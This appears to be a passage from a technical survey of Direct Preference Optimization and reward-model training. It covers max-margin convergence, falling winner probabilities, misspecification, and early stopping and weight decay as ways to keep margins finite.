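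However, the same concentration can appear when every pair is a support pair. Suppose the feature vectors are all at right angles, so that training on one pair does not affect the others, and that 10% of them have length 1 and the rest length 3. The max-margin direction needs every pair, because no pair gets margin from the others. Each pair's weight A_i is its margin divided by the squared length of Φ_i, and the single-pair equation gives the margin. The length-1 pairs, which the model fits most slowly, start with 10% of the total weight. Their share reaches 33% at a training time of 10 and 43% at 1,000, and approaches 50%. These numbers look much like the ones for GPT-2, but here they only reflect that the model fits some pairs more slowly than others.

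The gradient weights can concentrate even when the data are not separable. A mislabeled pair that the model never fits keeps a weight above one half and accumulates a large total, while the weights of easy pairs fade. The results for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models probably have a similar explanation. Their weights were still almost equal after one pass, and most of the concentration appeared during the second pass over the same pairs. The guaranteed convergence to the max-margin direction is far too slow to explain such a sudden change. So the experiments are good evidence that DPO quickly fits the easy pairs and then learns mainly from the others, but weak evidence that it approaches the max-margin direction.

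A direct test would measure how closely the weights align with the max-margin solution. *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods in machine learning, recommends tracking this alignment once a model classifies all its training data correctly, along with the smallest margin relative to the size of the weights, which should keep rising. This would be feasible for 100 preference pairs, because the dot products between the feature vectors are enough to find the max-margin direction in the linearized model. Sasaki and Sato reported the concentration of the weights but not this alignment.

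Theorists care about the max-margin direction mainly because it helps explain why models work on new data. As *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, a model with more features than examples can separate its training data in infinitely many directions, only some of which generalize well, and a large margin provides a generalization guarantee. For DPO, the guarantee would concern how well the policy ranks new pairs, not what it writes. In the bag-of-words example, the only pair is also the only support pair, so gradient descent moves exactly in the max-margin direction from the first step, but the policy still ends up writing "A A A".

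## What DPO training runs show

In the simplest case, where every response has its own parameter, DPO on separable data should eventually produce a policy that doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues tested this with a policy that chooses among three actions, a, b and c, with no prompt. They ran Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with nine pairs per batch, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same policy with identity preference optimization (IPO), their own loss, which gives each pair a finite target gap.

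### Experiments with three and four actions

The first dataset had one label per pair of actions, and the labels formed a complete ordering: a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. The DPO policy put all its probability on a at every regularization strength tested. The IPO policy stayed spread over several actions when the regularization was strong. The results were almost the same across seeds.

These runs were very long for such a small problem. Adam can move each parameter by about 0.01 per step, so the difference between two parameters could grow by as much as 360 nats over a run. Even at β = 1, where Adam slows down near a margin of 18, the odds between two actions would be about 66 million to one.

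Another experiment was meant to show that DPO gives zero probability to an action that never wins, but the printed dataset cannot produce that result. It contains only two labels, "a beats b" and "b beats a". The loss depends only on the difference between the parameters of a and b, so the parameter of the third action, c, receives no gradient. If the three actions start equally likely, c's probability stays close to one third. The preprint, which Azar and colleagues last revised in November 2023, contains the same two labels. One guess is that they meant a dataset in which a and c each beat b, which would fit their description because b never wins and nobody compares a with c. The general claim still holds for any action that has lost at least once and never won.

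*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two labels to show that contradictory data also leave the probability of an unseen response undetermined.

Azar and colleagues also tested DPO and IPO on four actions with known preference probabilities. The first action beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. The fourth beats every other action 75% of the time. They report that DPO favoured the first action and IPO favoured the fourth at a regularization strength of 0.1.

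The DPO result is puzzling if every pair appeared equally often in the data. Where the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss is zero, each action's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the best fit ranks actions by total wins. The fourth action wins 2.25 of its three comparisons on average and the first wins 1.49, so DPO should favour the fourth too. Perhaps the sampled comparisons were unbalanced, or the run had not converged.

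### Win rates that fall within a single pass

The best-known evidence that language models deteriorate under DPO comes from a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia models, which are now small and old, to summarize Reddit posts, using three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four checkpoints during a single pass over the data and again at the end.

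Win rates first rose and then fell as KL(π, π_ref) increased. In the runs with weak regularization, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best a quarter of the way through the pass, after which their win rates fell as KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference and showed little or no deterioration at the largest size.

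A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the win rates well. With d as the square root of KL(π, π_ref), it is

win rate ≈ d (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data do not single out this formula.

Separability is unlikely to explain these results, because they appear during the first pass through the training data. In that pass, every pair is new to the model, so each step follows, on average, the gradient of the loss over the whole population of possible pairs, including pairs that people would label differently. If people disagree enough, that population loss has a finite minimum even when the training set is separable. A model can exploit the lack of contradictions in its training set only after it has already seen the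 same pairs or very similar ones.

The rise in KL doesn't require separability either. At β = 0.01, matching a true preference of 80% takes a gap of 139 nats, so a policy can move away from its reference for a full pass over the data without reaching the correct gap.

SLiC also deteriorated, about as much as DPO, even though its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), becomes zero when a pair's margin m reaches 1 and the pair then stops contributing to the gradient. Limiting the margins evidently does not prevent the decline, though IPO's better results suggest that also penalizing margins above a target may help.

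For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking given pairs had much relation to the win rate of the policy's own responses. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both the training measures and win rate.

More recent runs have used larger models and different tests. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general dataset labeled by GPT-4, then tested it on the academic questions of MMLU-Pro. Overall accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1%, but accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% in history and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, overall accuracy on held-out questions reached 46.6%. They did not track these scores against KL, so the experiment shows that DPO can lower accuracy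 outside its training domain, but not at what KL the decline begins.

### Winners that lose probability

The DPO gradient often lowers the winner's log-probability. Pal and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues showed this both in theory and in experiments, according to *MaPPO* (2025). The margin still grows, because the loser's log-probability falls faster.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced this in about the simplest possible setting for a language model. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to respond with one token indicating agreement or disagreement. They first trained the model for one pass on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO to a single prompt with a single pair. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

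| Model | Preference | Probability of the winner | Some other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes with a leading space |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes with a leading space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

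Some of these shifts are harmless, since a leading space doesn't change the meaning of "Yes". But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" also made "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer, more likely.

A small example shows how this can happen. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and scores each possible next token by the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. Suppose that token vectors have two entries, one for agreement and one for how common the word is: No is (−1, 1), Never is (−1, 0) and Yes is (1, 2). To raise No relative to Never, training moves the hidden vector in the direction of their difference, (0, 1). This adds 1 to the score of No, 0 to that of Never and 2 to that of Yes. Yes gains the most because No and Never have the same agreement entry, which cancels in the subtraction, and Yes has the largest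 second entry. Training also changes the token vectors, which favors No, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. If H_w is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the winner, and H_l the same sum for the loser, then

CHES = H_w · H_l − (squared length of H_w)

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained on each subset separately. The higher the score, the more the winners' log-probabilities fell, and in the subsets with the lowest scores they rose. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the declines.

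The effect can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model generated two responses per prompt and was trained on its own pairs, with refusals labelled as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After training, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

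### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down the log-probability of one token, it lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's score rises most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.199 and 0.001, and training takes a small step of size η to reduce the third token's log-probability. The first token's log-probability rises by about 0.12η, while the second's falls by about 0.48η, although nothing in the data disfavors the second token.

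The squeezing effect cancels if the winner and loser are single tokens, because the winner's gradient lowers the score of every token other than these two by exactly as much as the loser's gradient raises it. In longer responses, the model predicts later tokens from different preceding text, so the two gradients apply to different predictions and no longer cancel. The squeezing then happens at the loser's positions and affects the winner through shared parameters.

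*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", losers that the model already considers very unlikely. DPO's gradient weight is not reduced for these pairs at the start of training, because it depends on how much the model's probabilities have changed from the reference model's, not on the loser's current probability.

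Other papers also report that response probabilities fall during DPO. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the probabilities of most responses fell much faster under DPO than under ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked 500 training examples and variants of their responses, and found that the preferred responses' probabilities fell even when the model had first been fine-tuned.

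Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation in *3D-Properties*. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten responses for 500 passes. The winners first became more likely and then less likely, while the probability of responses outside the data rose. Yan, Miao and colleagues attribute this to the derivative of the loss with respect to the loser's probability, which grows without limit as that probability goes to zero.

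But training does not adjust probabilities directly. The loss's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities have the same size, βσ(−m), and opposite signs, so an imbalance between them cannot explain why the preferred response's probability falls. In the toy model, the decline must come from the network's shared layers.

A model can improve even as the winners' probability falls. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winners before DPO, so the winners resemble its typical output. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average of log(π/π_ref) over the winners is then roughly −KL(π_ref, π), which starts at zero and is never positive. In their runs, win rates first improved as the winners became less likely, then got worse. However, this argument doesn't determine how far the winners' probability must fall, and it doesn't explain drops as large as the one from 0.99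 to 0.03.

### Perfect training accuracy without visible harm

*Zephyr*, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, ranked the training pairs perfectly after one pass of DPO. Its developers took this as a sign of strong overfitting, yet the model they trained for three passes scored best on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They used β = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10^(−7) and batches of 32 pairs.

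Perfect accuracy, taken literally, means that the training data were separable. This is much better evidence of separability in practice than parameter counts. The reward models of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, gave a quarter of their training pairs negative average margins. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 labeled Zephyr's data, and it is more consistent than a crowd of human judges.

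The benchmark results show that a policy can keep improving after it has separated its training data, but the test was lenient. GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the MT-Bench answers, so the policy may have scored well for habits it learned from those labels. The developers also stopped training after three passes, and accuracy does not measure how large the margins had become.

### Rival explanations

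Poor coverage is one alternative explanation to separability. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO cannot make a good response more likely if the data contain no similar response. This claim is too strong when responses share parameters. Song and colleagues showed a case in which an unseen response gained the most probability from training. It is more accurate to say that when coverage is poor, the data do not control which responses gain probability, so those responses may be good or bad.

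Experiments with responses from different sources support this version. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The 13-billion-parameter model earned the top score on 32.2% of problems before training. This rose to 37.1% when both responses in each pair came from the model itself, and fell to 26.8% when both came from elsewhere. The 33-billion-parameter model started at 44.5% and rose to 47.5% with its own responses and 46.6% with responses from elsewhere, so the source mattered much less. The two kinds of pairs also differed in how hard it was to tell the two responses apart, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

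The reference model's probabilities are a poor guide to how well the preference data covers an action. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tested this with three actions, using a reference model that favoured a poor action and data that mostly concerned the best one. χ²PO, which treats actions that are rare under the reference model as uncertain, failed to choose the best action even though the data covered it well.

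Gopalan and colleagues offer another explanation, misspecification, meaning that no policy in the model class corresponds to the true rewards. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has only one parameter, θ. Its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and increases θ. This lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest true reward.

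At β = 1, the solution is close to θ = 1. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Two-stage RLHF with accurate rewards would never do worse than the starting policy. The failure depends on unbalanced data. θ moves in the wrong direction only when the first and third responses are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as either of the other two pairs, assuming those two pairs appear equally often.

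Separability plays no part in this example, which assumes unlimited data and exact minimization and has a finite solution. Poor coverage in the usual sense is not the problem either, since the reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

It is less clear whether misspecification matters much in large models. AuxDPO, a variant of DPO by Gopalan and colleagues, gives each training response an additional adjustable reward. It raised Llama's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 39.3%, compared with 27.1% for DPO. But the additional rewards can also supply part of each pair's margin, so the policy needs to change less to fit the data, and these smaller changes could explain the improvement.

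Shared parameters have the most direct experimental support as an explanation for why winning responses lose probability. Razin and colleagues saw this happen with a single pair, so contradictions between prompts cannot be the cause. Their subsets of UltraFeedback all had the same number of pairs and the same loss, yet the winners' probability fell in some and rose in others. They obtained similar results with IPO, whose target is finite. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on one pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to responses outside the data. Winners can therefore lose probability without an infinite target.

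These explanations can all be true of the same run, but they make different predictions about what would change the outcome.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separable data | Gaps keep growing over many passes, but settle if every pair has conflicting labels | Clear with three actions, hard to isolate in short language model runs |
| Poor coverage | Adding pairs of the policy's own responses improves quality under the same loss | Large effect in the smaller Baichuan2 model, small in the larger |
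| Misspecification | Harm persists with many labels per pair and depends on how often each pair appears | Proved for a policy with one parameter |
| Similar responses sharing parameters | Winners fall when the pair's hidden vectors are similar, even with a finite target | Found in three model families |

To separate the first explanation from the others, researchers could collect many labels for each pair, then train one policy on a single label per pair and another on the observed label frequencies, using the same responses, model and learning rate. If the gaps grew more in the first policy, the extra growth would come from treating each label as unanimous.

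### How close short runs come to the limit

Zephyr's perfect accuracy shows that one pass can put every pair in the right order. But the max-margin theorem describes much larger margins than short runs seem to reach. In Kruzhilov's runs, the average margin on held-out pairs was only about 1.7 at β = 0.075 and 3.6 at β = 0.3. The gradient weights that Sasaki and Sato measured were still almost equal after one pass.

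Small learning rates also keep short runs away from the limit. At Zephyr's peak rate, Adam moves a parameter by at most about 0.0005 in 1,000 steps, compared with 10 in the three-action experiment. Changes this small make the linear approximation more plausible, although billions of them can still add up to a large change in the output. The parameters' direction is also unlikely to have time to converge.

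The winners' probability can start to fall long before any of this matters. In Hugging Face's public training log for *zephyr 7b dpo qlora*, a one-pass run, the winners' average implicit reward was +0.05 after a tenth of the pass and −0.23 after a fifth. The losers averaged −0.50 by then, so the average margin was only 0.27. At that margin, the gradient weight is 0.43, close to its initial value of 0.5. If β was 0.1, as in the original Zephyr recipe, the winners had already lost 2.3 nats on average, a tenfold drop in probability.

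## Early stopping and weight decay

Stopping training early or penalizing large weights can keep margins finite without changing the loss or the data. For linear rewards trained by gradient descent, the two methods have nearly the same effect. They differ more in large models, mainly because ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards the reference model.

### What a good stopping time achieves

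*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets that are separable even though their labels are noisy. The features are Gaussian, and the labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*, which is the Bradley-Terry model when the labels are preferences. There are at least as many features as examples, so gradient descent can eventually fit every label, including those that went against the majority preference.

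They prove that for every problem of this type, some stopping time brings the expected loss on new data close to its lowest possible value, and that the remaining gap vanishes as the number of examples n grows. The predictions also become calibrated, because their calibration error, the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, is at most half this gap.

The proof stops training when the training loss falls to the level that the true weights would have on the same data. It relies on an inequality for gradient descent that starts from zero with a small learning rate η. After t steps, the weights w_t satisfy, for any other weights u,

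|w_t − u|² / (2ηt) + loss(w_t) ≤ |u|² / (2ηt) + loss(u)

If u is the true weight vector w*, the inequality implies that w_t is no further from w* than w* is from zero until the training loss falls below loss(w*). The weights are then at most about twice as long as the true ones when training stops. If n is large, the training loss is close to the expected loss on new data for all weights of limited length, so the low training loss at that point is not just a result of fitting noise.

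If the true weights w* are very long, the proof compares w_t with a version of w* that keeps only the most important components. This adds an error term for the components left out. When w* has finite length, Wu and colleagues get a faster rate by stopping later.

Nobody knows the true weights, so nobody can follow this rule exactly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. Repeated labels could give a rough estimate of the right level, though. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair, the true rewards have an average loss of

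0.8 log(1/0.8) + 0.2 log(1/0.2) = 0.50

and a training loss well below 0.50 means that the model is fitting noise. The average size of the majority is not enough to calculate this level. If half the pairs were unanimous and the other half split 60 to 40, the average majority would still be 80%, but the level would be 0.34.

### What convergence costs

Wu and colleagues also prove that training to convergence makes the predicted probabilities inaccurate. By the max-margin theorem, the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. The expected loss on new data then goes to infinity because, with noisy labels, any direction ranks some new pairs incorrectly. The calibration error stays above a positive constant because every prediction approaches 0 or 1. For a pair on which people split 80 to 20, the squared error approaches 0.04 if the model favours the majority's choice and 0.64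 if it doesn't.

They also studied the error rate, which does not depend on the length of the weights, in problems where few features matter and the total number of features is about n log n. Any weights that fit all n labels have an error rate above the best possible one by at least a constant divided by √(log n). Halving this bound requires quadrupling log n, for example by increasing n from a thousand to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks.

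Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, found a similar gap without assuming that few features matter. Their data come from two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one per class, with some labels flipped at random. If there are about n log n features, weights that fit every label have an excess error of at least a constant divided by log n. With early stopping, the excess error can fall as fast as log n / n when the variances of the features decay exponentially, which no method can improve on. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the error on new data fell and then rose as gradient descent approached a perfect fit. Their stopping time also depends on unknown quantities, since training stops when the weights are four times as long as the best ones.

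These theorems are strong evidence that fitting every noisy label can be harmful, but not that it always is. Wu and colleagues cite other high-dimensional problems in which the max-margin solution predicts well. The theorems also assume fixed features and plain gradient descent, so a developer cannot use them to work out how many steps of Adam to run on a language model.

### Stopping early is like adding a penalty

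An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, so the total has a finite minimizer even when the data are separable. Wu and colleagues compared this minimizer, u_λ, with the weights w_t that unpenalized gradient descent reaches after t steps, setting

λ = 1 / (ηt)

For any smooth convex loss, the distance between w_t and u_λ is at most |w_t|/√2. The angle between them is therefore at most 45 degrees, and w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as u_λ. This range is wide, but it holds at every stopping time, so training for twice as long is roughly like halving the penalty.

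The two methods also have the same limiting direction. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that the direction of the regularized solution approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. Their argument compares two directions that both rank every pair correctly. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and, at unit length, the smallest margin is 0.2 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. For weights of length s, the total loss is at most about 10,000 e^(−0.2s) in the first direction and at least about e^(−0.1s) in the second, so the first has the lower loss once s exceeds about 92. A weak enough penalty allows weights of that length, so the solution cannot keep pointing in the second direction.

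But at s = 92, the smallest margins are about 18 and 9, far larger than in normal preference training, so this worst-case argument is weak evidence about the direction under a moderate penalty.

*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) extended the connection to every convex loss that strictly decreases towards zero. If either gradient descent or the penalized solution converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one. This holds even for losses with polynomial tails, where the shared direction can differ from the max-margin direction.

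The weights w_t and u_λ may not converge to each other even if their directions agree in the limit. Wu and colleagues show that, with a suitable λ for each t, the distance between them goes to zero if the support pairs that contribute to the max-margin direction span all the feature differences. They also give a two-example dataset for which the distance grows without limit, though only about as fast as log log |w_t|.

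The earlier example with feature differences (1, 0) and (3, 1) is a counterexample to their conjecture that the distance always goes to either zero or infinity. In that example, the second weight converges to about 0.24 under gradient flow, but goes to zero in the penalized solution as λ shrinks. If λ is chosen so that the two first weights are equal, the distance converges to about 0.24.

### One pair with an L2 penalty

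For one pair with a feature difference of 1, the margin equals the single weight w, and the penalized loss is

log(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w²

Setting its derivative to zero gives σ(−w) = λw. The left side falls as w grows and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution. The last column of the table shows the margin that unpenalized gradient flow reaches at training time 1/λ.

| Penalty λ | Margin with the penalty | Predicted probability | Margin of gradient flow at time 1/λ |
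|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 83.6% | 2.18 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 96.6% | 4.57 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% | 6.90 |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 99.93% | 9.21 |

Cutting the penalty λ to a tenth adds only about 2 to the margin, so a developer who misses the best λ by a factor of two changes the margin by at most 0.69. In this example, gradient flow reaches a margin about 30% larger than the penalized one, well within the range that Wu and colleagues prove.

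A finite margin can still be too large. If 80% of people prefer the winner, the correct margin is 1.39, which requires λ = 0.14. The developer cannot infer that percentage from a single label, so they have to choose λ with held-out data.

A single value of λ also cannot suit pairs whose feature differences vary widely in length. If c is the squared length of a pair's feature difference, the equation becomes σ(−m) = λm/c. With λ = 0.01, a pair with c = 1,000 reaches a margin of 9.3, the same as a pair with c = 1 under a penalty a thousand times weaker. With the feature differences (1, 0) and (3, 1), a penalty of λ = 0.01 on the summed loss gives margins of about 3.4 and 10.1. The penalty limits the margins but keeps almost the same three-to-one ratio as unpenalized training.

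### Weight decay towards zero or towards the reference

In plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as an L2 penalty, which on its own would shrink all weights toward zero.

Zero is a sensible target for weight decay in the final linear layer of a reward model, which developers add just before preference training. If this layer's weights are zero, every response gets the same reward and every prediction is 50%. But the rest of the reward model comes from pretraining, as does the whole policy in DPO. A language model with all weights equal to zero gives every token the same probability, which makes it very different from the reference model.

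The linear approximation shows how different the two resting points are. Write θ_0 for the reference weights and x_n for the feature difference of pair n. If a run with a penalty on the weights' distance from zero converges, the solution is

θ = (1/λ) Σ σ(−m_n) x_n

The reference weights have disappeared, except for their influence on the margins. In any direction that doesn't affect the preference pairs, the weights are zero, which erases whatever pretraining had stored there. If the penalty is (λ/2)|θ − θ_0|² instead, the solution is

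θ = θ_0 + (1/λ) Σ σ(−m_n) x_n

and the weights keep their reference values in those directions. The margins are finite in both cases, but only the distance penalty starts from the assumption that the reference model is right unless the data say otherwise.

In practice, developers do not train long enough for weight decay to erase anything. With AdamW, a learning rate of 10^(−5) and a decay constant of 0.1, each weight shrinks by one part in a million per step, or 1% over 10,000 steps. At the learning rate of 5 × 10^(−7) that the Zephyr developers used for DPO, the same decay constant shrinks the weights by 0.05% over the same number of steps. For a weight of 0.02, Adam's normal update is about 500 times as large as the decay. At these settings, weight decay is probably too weak to damage the pretrained model or to limit the margins much.

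Developers can get a pull towards the reference weights more cheaply by stopping early. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, derive a version of the inequality above for gradient descent from any starting point θ_0. With λ = 1/(ηt), the weights θ_t after t steps satisfy

loss(θ_t) + (λ/4)|θ_t − θ_0|² ≤ minimum over θ of [ loss(θ) + λ|θ − θ_0|² ]

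Gradient descent brings a lightly penalized loss at least as low as the minimum of a more heavily penalized one. The penalty measures how far the weights are from their initial values, which in DPO are the reference model's weights. The result requires a convex loss, so for a language model it applies only within the linear approximation, and it does not cover Adam.

Low-rank adapters also change the target of weight decay from zero weights to the reference model. They freeze each original weight matrix and add to it the product of two much smaller matrices, one of which usually starts at zero. Only the small matrices change during training, so decaying them to zero brings back the reference model. The decay is still slow, shrinking the small matrices by 1% in 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 10^(−4) and a decay constant of 0.1.

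An L2 penalty on the two factors differs from an L2 penalty on their product. If the factors are single numbers a and b with product d, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|d|, so the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) amounts to λ|d|, which grows more slowly than d² when d is large. For the single pair above, the fitted margin becomes log((1 − λ)/λ), or 4.6 at λ = 0.01, compared with 3.4 for an L2 penalty on d.

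A penalty on weights does not directly control how far the policy's probabilities move, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large log-ratio gap.

### Which measurement should decide when to stop

Accuracy on held-out pairs is the easiest stopping criterion to understand, but it cannot detect inflated margins. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes responses longer, trained reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two passes through the data. It also reports five-pass runs in which accuracy had not fallen significantly by the end. If margins kept growing in those runs, accuracy would not have shown it.

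Held-out log loss responds to inflated margins, but it combines two kinds of error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits it into calibration error, which can be removed by correcting the probabilities, and refinement error, which remains after the best correction. In the paper's experiments, the two errors were lowest at different times during training, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss was not the best on either.

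Their solution is to rescale the predictions of every checkpoint, choose the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss after rescaling, and keep the rescaled version. Suppose an early checkpoint of a reward model ranks 72% of pairs correctly with calibrated margins of 0.94, and a later one ranks 75% correctly with margins of 2.5. The held-out losses are 0.59 and 0.70, so ordinary early stopping picks the early checkpoint. Rescaling lowers the later checkpoint's loss to 0.56, so their method picks that one instead.

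Berta and colleagues tested this method on image classifiers and 196 tabular datasets. It gave lower test loss than ordinary early stopping followed by rescaling for the image classifiers and for most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on small or easy datasets were less clear. The experiments didn't include reward models, but the method should suit them well because developers can rescale a reward model before using it.

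It suits DPO less well because rescaling the margins after training doesn't change the policy's probabilities. A DPO developer therefore also needs to know how much the policy has changed and whether its responses have improved.

KL(π, π_ref) measures the movement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a way to decide how much of it the data can justify. In their theoretical model, the rewards of different responses are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation s, there are M comparisons, and each response is a possible answer to a prompt with probability p. With a KL budget of K, the average reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most

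s √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. They provide no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N Gaussian variables exceeds their mean by at most s√(2 log N), which explains the logarithm. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference cannot raise the limit.

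For 300,000 comparisons, that point is at most 13.3 nats, and ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats. Song and colleagues measured divergences of 45 and 69 nats after DPO on summaries, but this doesn't prove that those policies had gone too far. In the theoretical model, comparing two responses gives no information about any third, whereas real models generalize. Changes in wording that don't affect quality can also increase a policy's KL divergence.

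The logarithmic relationship itself has good support. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They optimized the reward by best-of-n selection and by reweighting responses, so the formula remains untested for DPO.

Win rate is the only one of these metrics that measures the quality of the policy's own responses. It matters most for DPO, where Rafailov and colleagues found that neither training loss nor accuracy on given pairs predicted it well. But it is expensive and noisy. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between two separately tested checkpoints has a standard error of 3.2 points. A developer who tests ten checkpoints and keeps the highest scorer may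 be choosing one that scored highest by chance. If two checkpoints have similar win rates, it seems sensible to keep the one with the lower KL.

### One pass in practice

Most published recipes for Bradley-Terry reward models train for one epoch. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used one epoch for InstructGPT's reward model and found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. More recent papers often do the same. *RLBFF* (2025) uses one epoch because Bradley-Terry models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also uses one, with AdamW and a learning rate of 10^(−5).

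The experiments behind this habit do not all agree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), training a Bradley-Terry model for more than one pass led to a much higher validation loss and worse RewardBench scores, so both its calibration and its ranking of responses got worse. The same paper used two passes to train models that predict numerical ratings. A second pass may be safer for these models because ratings are finite targets, but the two types of model also used different labels.

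Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that training for more than one pass can help, contrary to what they call the accepted best practice. Their benchmark mostly measures accuracy, so inflated margins barely lower the score. A model could improve on this test while its probabilities get worse, as in the example with 72% and 75% accuracy. They also warn that the top-scoring model may not be the best one for RLHF, where results can degrade significantly if the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

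Some of the disagreement may arise because the number of passes is a poor measure of how much a model has trained. *RLBFF* tried learning rates from 1 × 10^(−6) to 3 × 10^(−6). With the same data and batch size, Adam can move each weight further in one pass at 10^(−5) than in three passes at 3 × 10^(−6). A rule about passes is useful mainly because a model cannot memorize labels before it sees them.

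There is much less evidence about weight decay. *RED* (2024) trained reward models for two passes with a decay constant of 0.1, which doesn't show whether decay helped. At its highest learning rate, 2 × 10^(−5), the decay would shrink the weights by at most 2% over 10,000 steps, so the length of the run probably mattered more. A useful experiment would compare no decay, decay towards zero and decay towards the reference weights at the same training loss, and measure held-out loss and KL for each.

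For DPO, the best number of passes is even less certain. Zephyr did best on chat benchmarks after three passes, whereas the summarization models of Rafailov and colleagues often peaked within the first. The two projects used different models, data and learning rates, so neither result gives a general rule. Saving several checkpoints during the first pass adds little overhead, and a developer needs them to return to an early peak.

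## Label smoothing and losses with a finite target

Early stopping keeps margins finite only because the run ends. Developers can also change the labels or the loss so that each pair has a finite best margin, and training then converges to that margin however long it runs. But in DPO, a policy with finite margins can still be very far from the reference model.

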